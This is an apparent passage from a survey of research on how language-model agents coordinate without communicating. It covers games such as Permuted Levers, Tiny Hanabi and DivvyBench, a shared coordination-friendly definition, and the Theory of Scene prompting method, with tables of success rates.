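Permuted Levers shows that two copies of one rule can be worse partners than two different rules. Claude's programs scored 2.3 out of 10 when paired with copies of themselves but 9.2 when paired with each other. A simple explanation fits these scores. If both players always copy the partner's last choice among five levers, they keep swapping levers unless they match in the first round, and average 2 points. If one copies and the other stays put, they match from the second round on and average 9.2.

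### Competing cues

In Tiny Hanabi, alphabetical and numerical order can help or hurt coordination, depending on the version of the game. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which one with action A or action C. In the Fixed version, either code works equally well, and most programs followed the order of the letters and numbers, using A for 1 and C for 2. Programs written by different models therefore averaged 9.5 out of 10. A method such as Other-Play, which ignores names, would choose a safe option worth 8. In the original version, only the reverse code earns the full reward. Some programs used it while others still followed the alphabet, and the average fell to 6.5.

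In Hayler and colleagues' Semantic Selection game, two players must choose the same lever. One lever is worth the most, 1.01 points, and a big red arrow points to another. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever worth the most. Both cues are obvious, but a model that follows one fails to coordinate with a partner that follows the other.

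### A shared statement of principles

Zero-shot coordination allows designers to agree on a general method, so Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same short text, a *coordination-friendly definition*. The definition instructs them to reject any plan that uses a signal when another would work equally well, or that assigns roles that could just as well be swapped.

This solved Cat and Dog for the text agents, which all removed the wall and earned 5 points. The code agents' average score with other models rose from −0.5 to 4.5, and the code agents also agreed on the 1.01 lever in Semantic Selection. The text reduced the rate of serious failures in six of the nine games for text agents using Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for those using GPT-5.2.

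Avoiding arbitrary conventions hurts performance when a convention would have worked. In Ad Hoc Conventions, where players can learn a code during the ten rounds, Grok's text agents had scored 95.8 with copies of themselves. With the shared text, they took the safe option every time and scored 50. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, code agents gave up the alphabetical code that nearly all of them shared, and their average with other models fell from 9.5 to 7.1. In Brittle Bridge, Grok's text agents stopped losing points to collapses, but their failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each waited for the other to go first.

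An automated search found a shorter text, which tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations. It helped Grok's text agents more than the handwritten one did, but neither improved scores in a small version of Hanabi.

The appendix of the paper covers newer models. The table shows how often they removed the wall as Alice, without the shared text.

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
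|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped these three, but it had made the smaller GPT-5 mini worse. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, while the small Qwen3-14B removed it over 95% of the time. Greater general ability alone doesn't seem to improve coordination with strangers.

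In a further test, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played Cat and Dog in every combination. They averaged 3.3 points without help, 4.3 after seeing examples of good coordination in other games, and exactly 5 in every combination with the shared text. Each combination played only five games, so the first two averages are rough. These results may not hold for models released since.

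### Dividing targets without messages

A rule against arbitrary roles can't divide a task between identical agents, since any division gives them roles that could be reversed. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, took the opposite approach in September 2026 and taught agents to use an arbitrary label. Their test, DivvyBench, gives two agents ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls. At each step, both choose a target at the same time, without exchanging messages. There are three versions:

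- **Competitive.** An agent takes a target only if the other agent doesn't choose it in the same step.
- **Cooperative.** The agents take a target only if they both choose it in the same step.
- **Mixed.** Some targets are of each kind.

Both agents use the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the same prompt, except that one is called Leader and the other Follower. These labels alone didn't help them coordinate. With no randomness in the models' output, both agents chose the same target, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again, so they completed no Competitive rounds.

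*Theory of Scene* is a set of instructions that makes each agent work through four points before it acts:

1. Describe the current situation.
2. Decide whether the labels and the scene already say who does what.
3. Decide whether each target needs both agents, only one, or several stages in turn.
4. Put the targets in order, work out a division for the whole team and take the part that belongs to its own label.

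The researchers compared this with other instructions, running 150 rounds of each version. The other instructions included the focal-point prompt from Aharon and colleagues and the shared text from Hayler and colleagues, both described above. In this test, theory of mind means predicting the partner's move and responding to it.

| Instructions | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
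| Choose the most useful action | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Choose what stands out | 47% | 42% | 50% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 57% | 67% | 36% |
| Theory of mind | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Agents using theory of mind correctly predicted their partner's choice over 90% of the time in the Cooperative version, where prediction was least needed, but only about 30% of the time in the Competitive one. Prediction can fail because, if an agent predicts that its copy will go left and so goes right, the copy can reason the same way and go right too.

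The label matters because it is the only difference between the agents. With identical descriptions and no randomness, Theory of Scene succeeded in 0.7% of Competitive rounds. Calling the agents A0 and A1 raised this to 93%, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100%.

However, the Competitive version doesn't require a cue. Two agents that chose among the remaining targets at random would collide one time in eight at first, then one time in six, four and two as the targets ran out. They would waste 1.7 steps on average and still finish within ten steps 98% of the time. Raising the randomness of the models' output to a high setting was evidently no substitute for deliberate random draws, and agents with identical descriptions succeeded only 11% of the time. The harder part of the test is recognizing when to separate and when to meet, since random draws would almost never complete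 the Cooperative version. Removing the third instruction, which covers this, cut success in the Mixed version from 99% to 18%.

The agents' choices also depended on the order of the list. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the list for one agent, the success rate of agents told to choose the most useful action fell from 97% to 0% in the Cooperative version and rose from 41% to 95% in the Competitive one. These agents had apparently been choosing from the top of the list. Theory of Scene still succeeded in 93% of Cooperative rounds and 83% of Mixed ones, often because the agents sorted the targets by name instead. Sorting helps only if both agents see the same names in the same language.

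Unlike the shared text from Hayler and colleagues, the method doesn't need both agents to follow it. It succeeded in 97% of rounds when the partner was choosing the most useful action, and in at least 98% when the partner used the same instructions with a different model. Yuan and colleagues also increased the team from two agents to five, numbering them instead of calling them Leader and Follower, and the success rate stayed close to 100%. This shows that a shared ordering can work with more agents, but every agent in those larger teams had the same model and instructions, so separately designed agents might not choose the same ordering.
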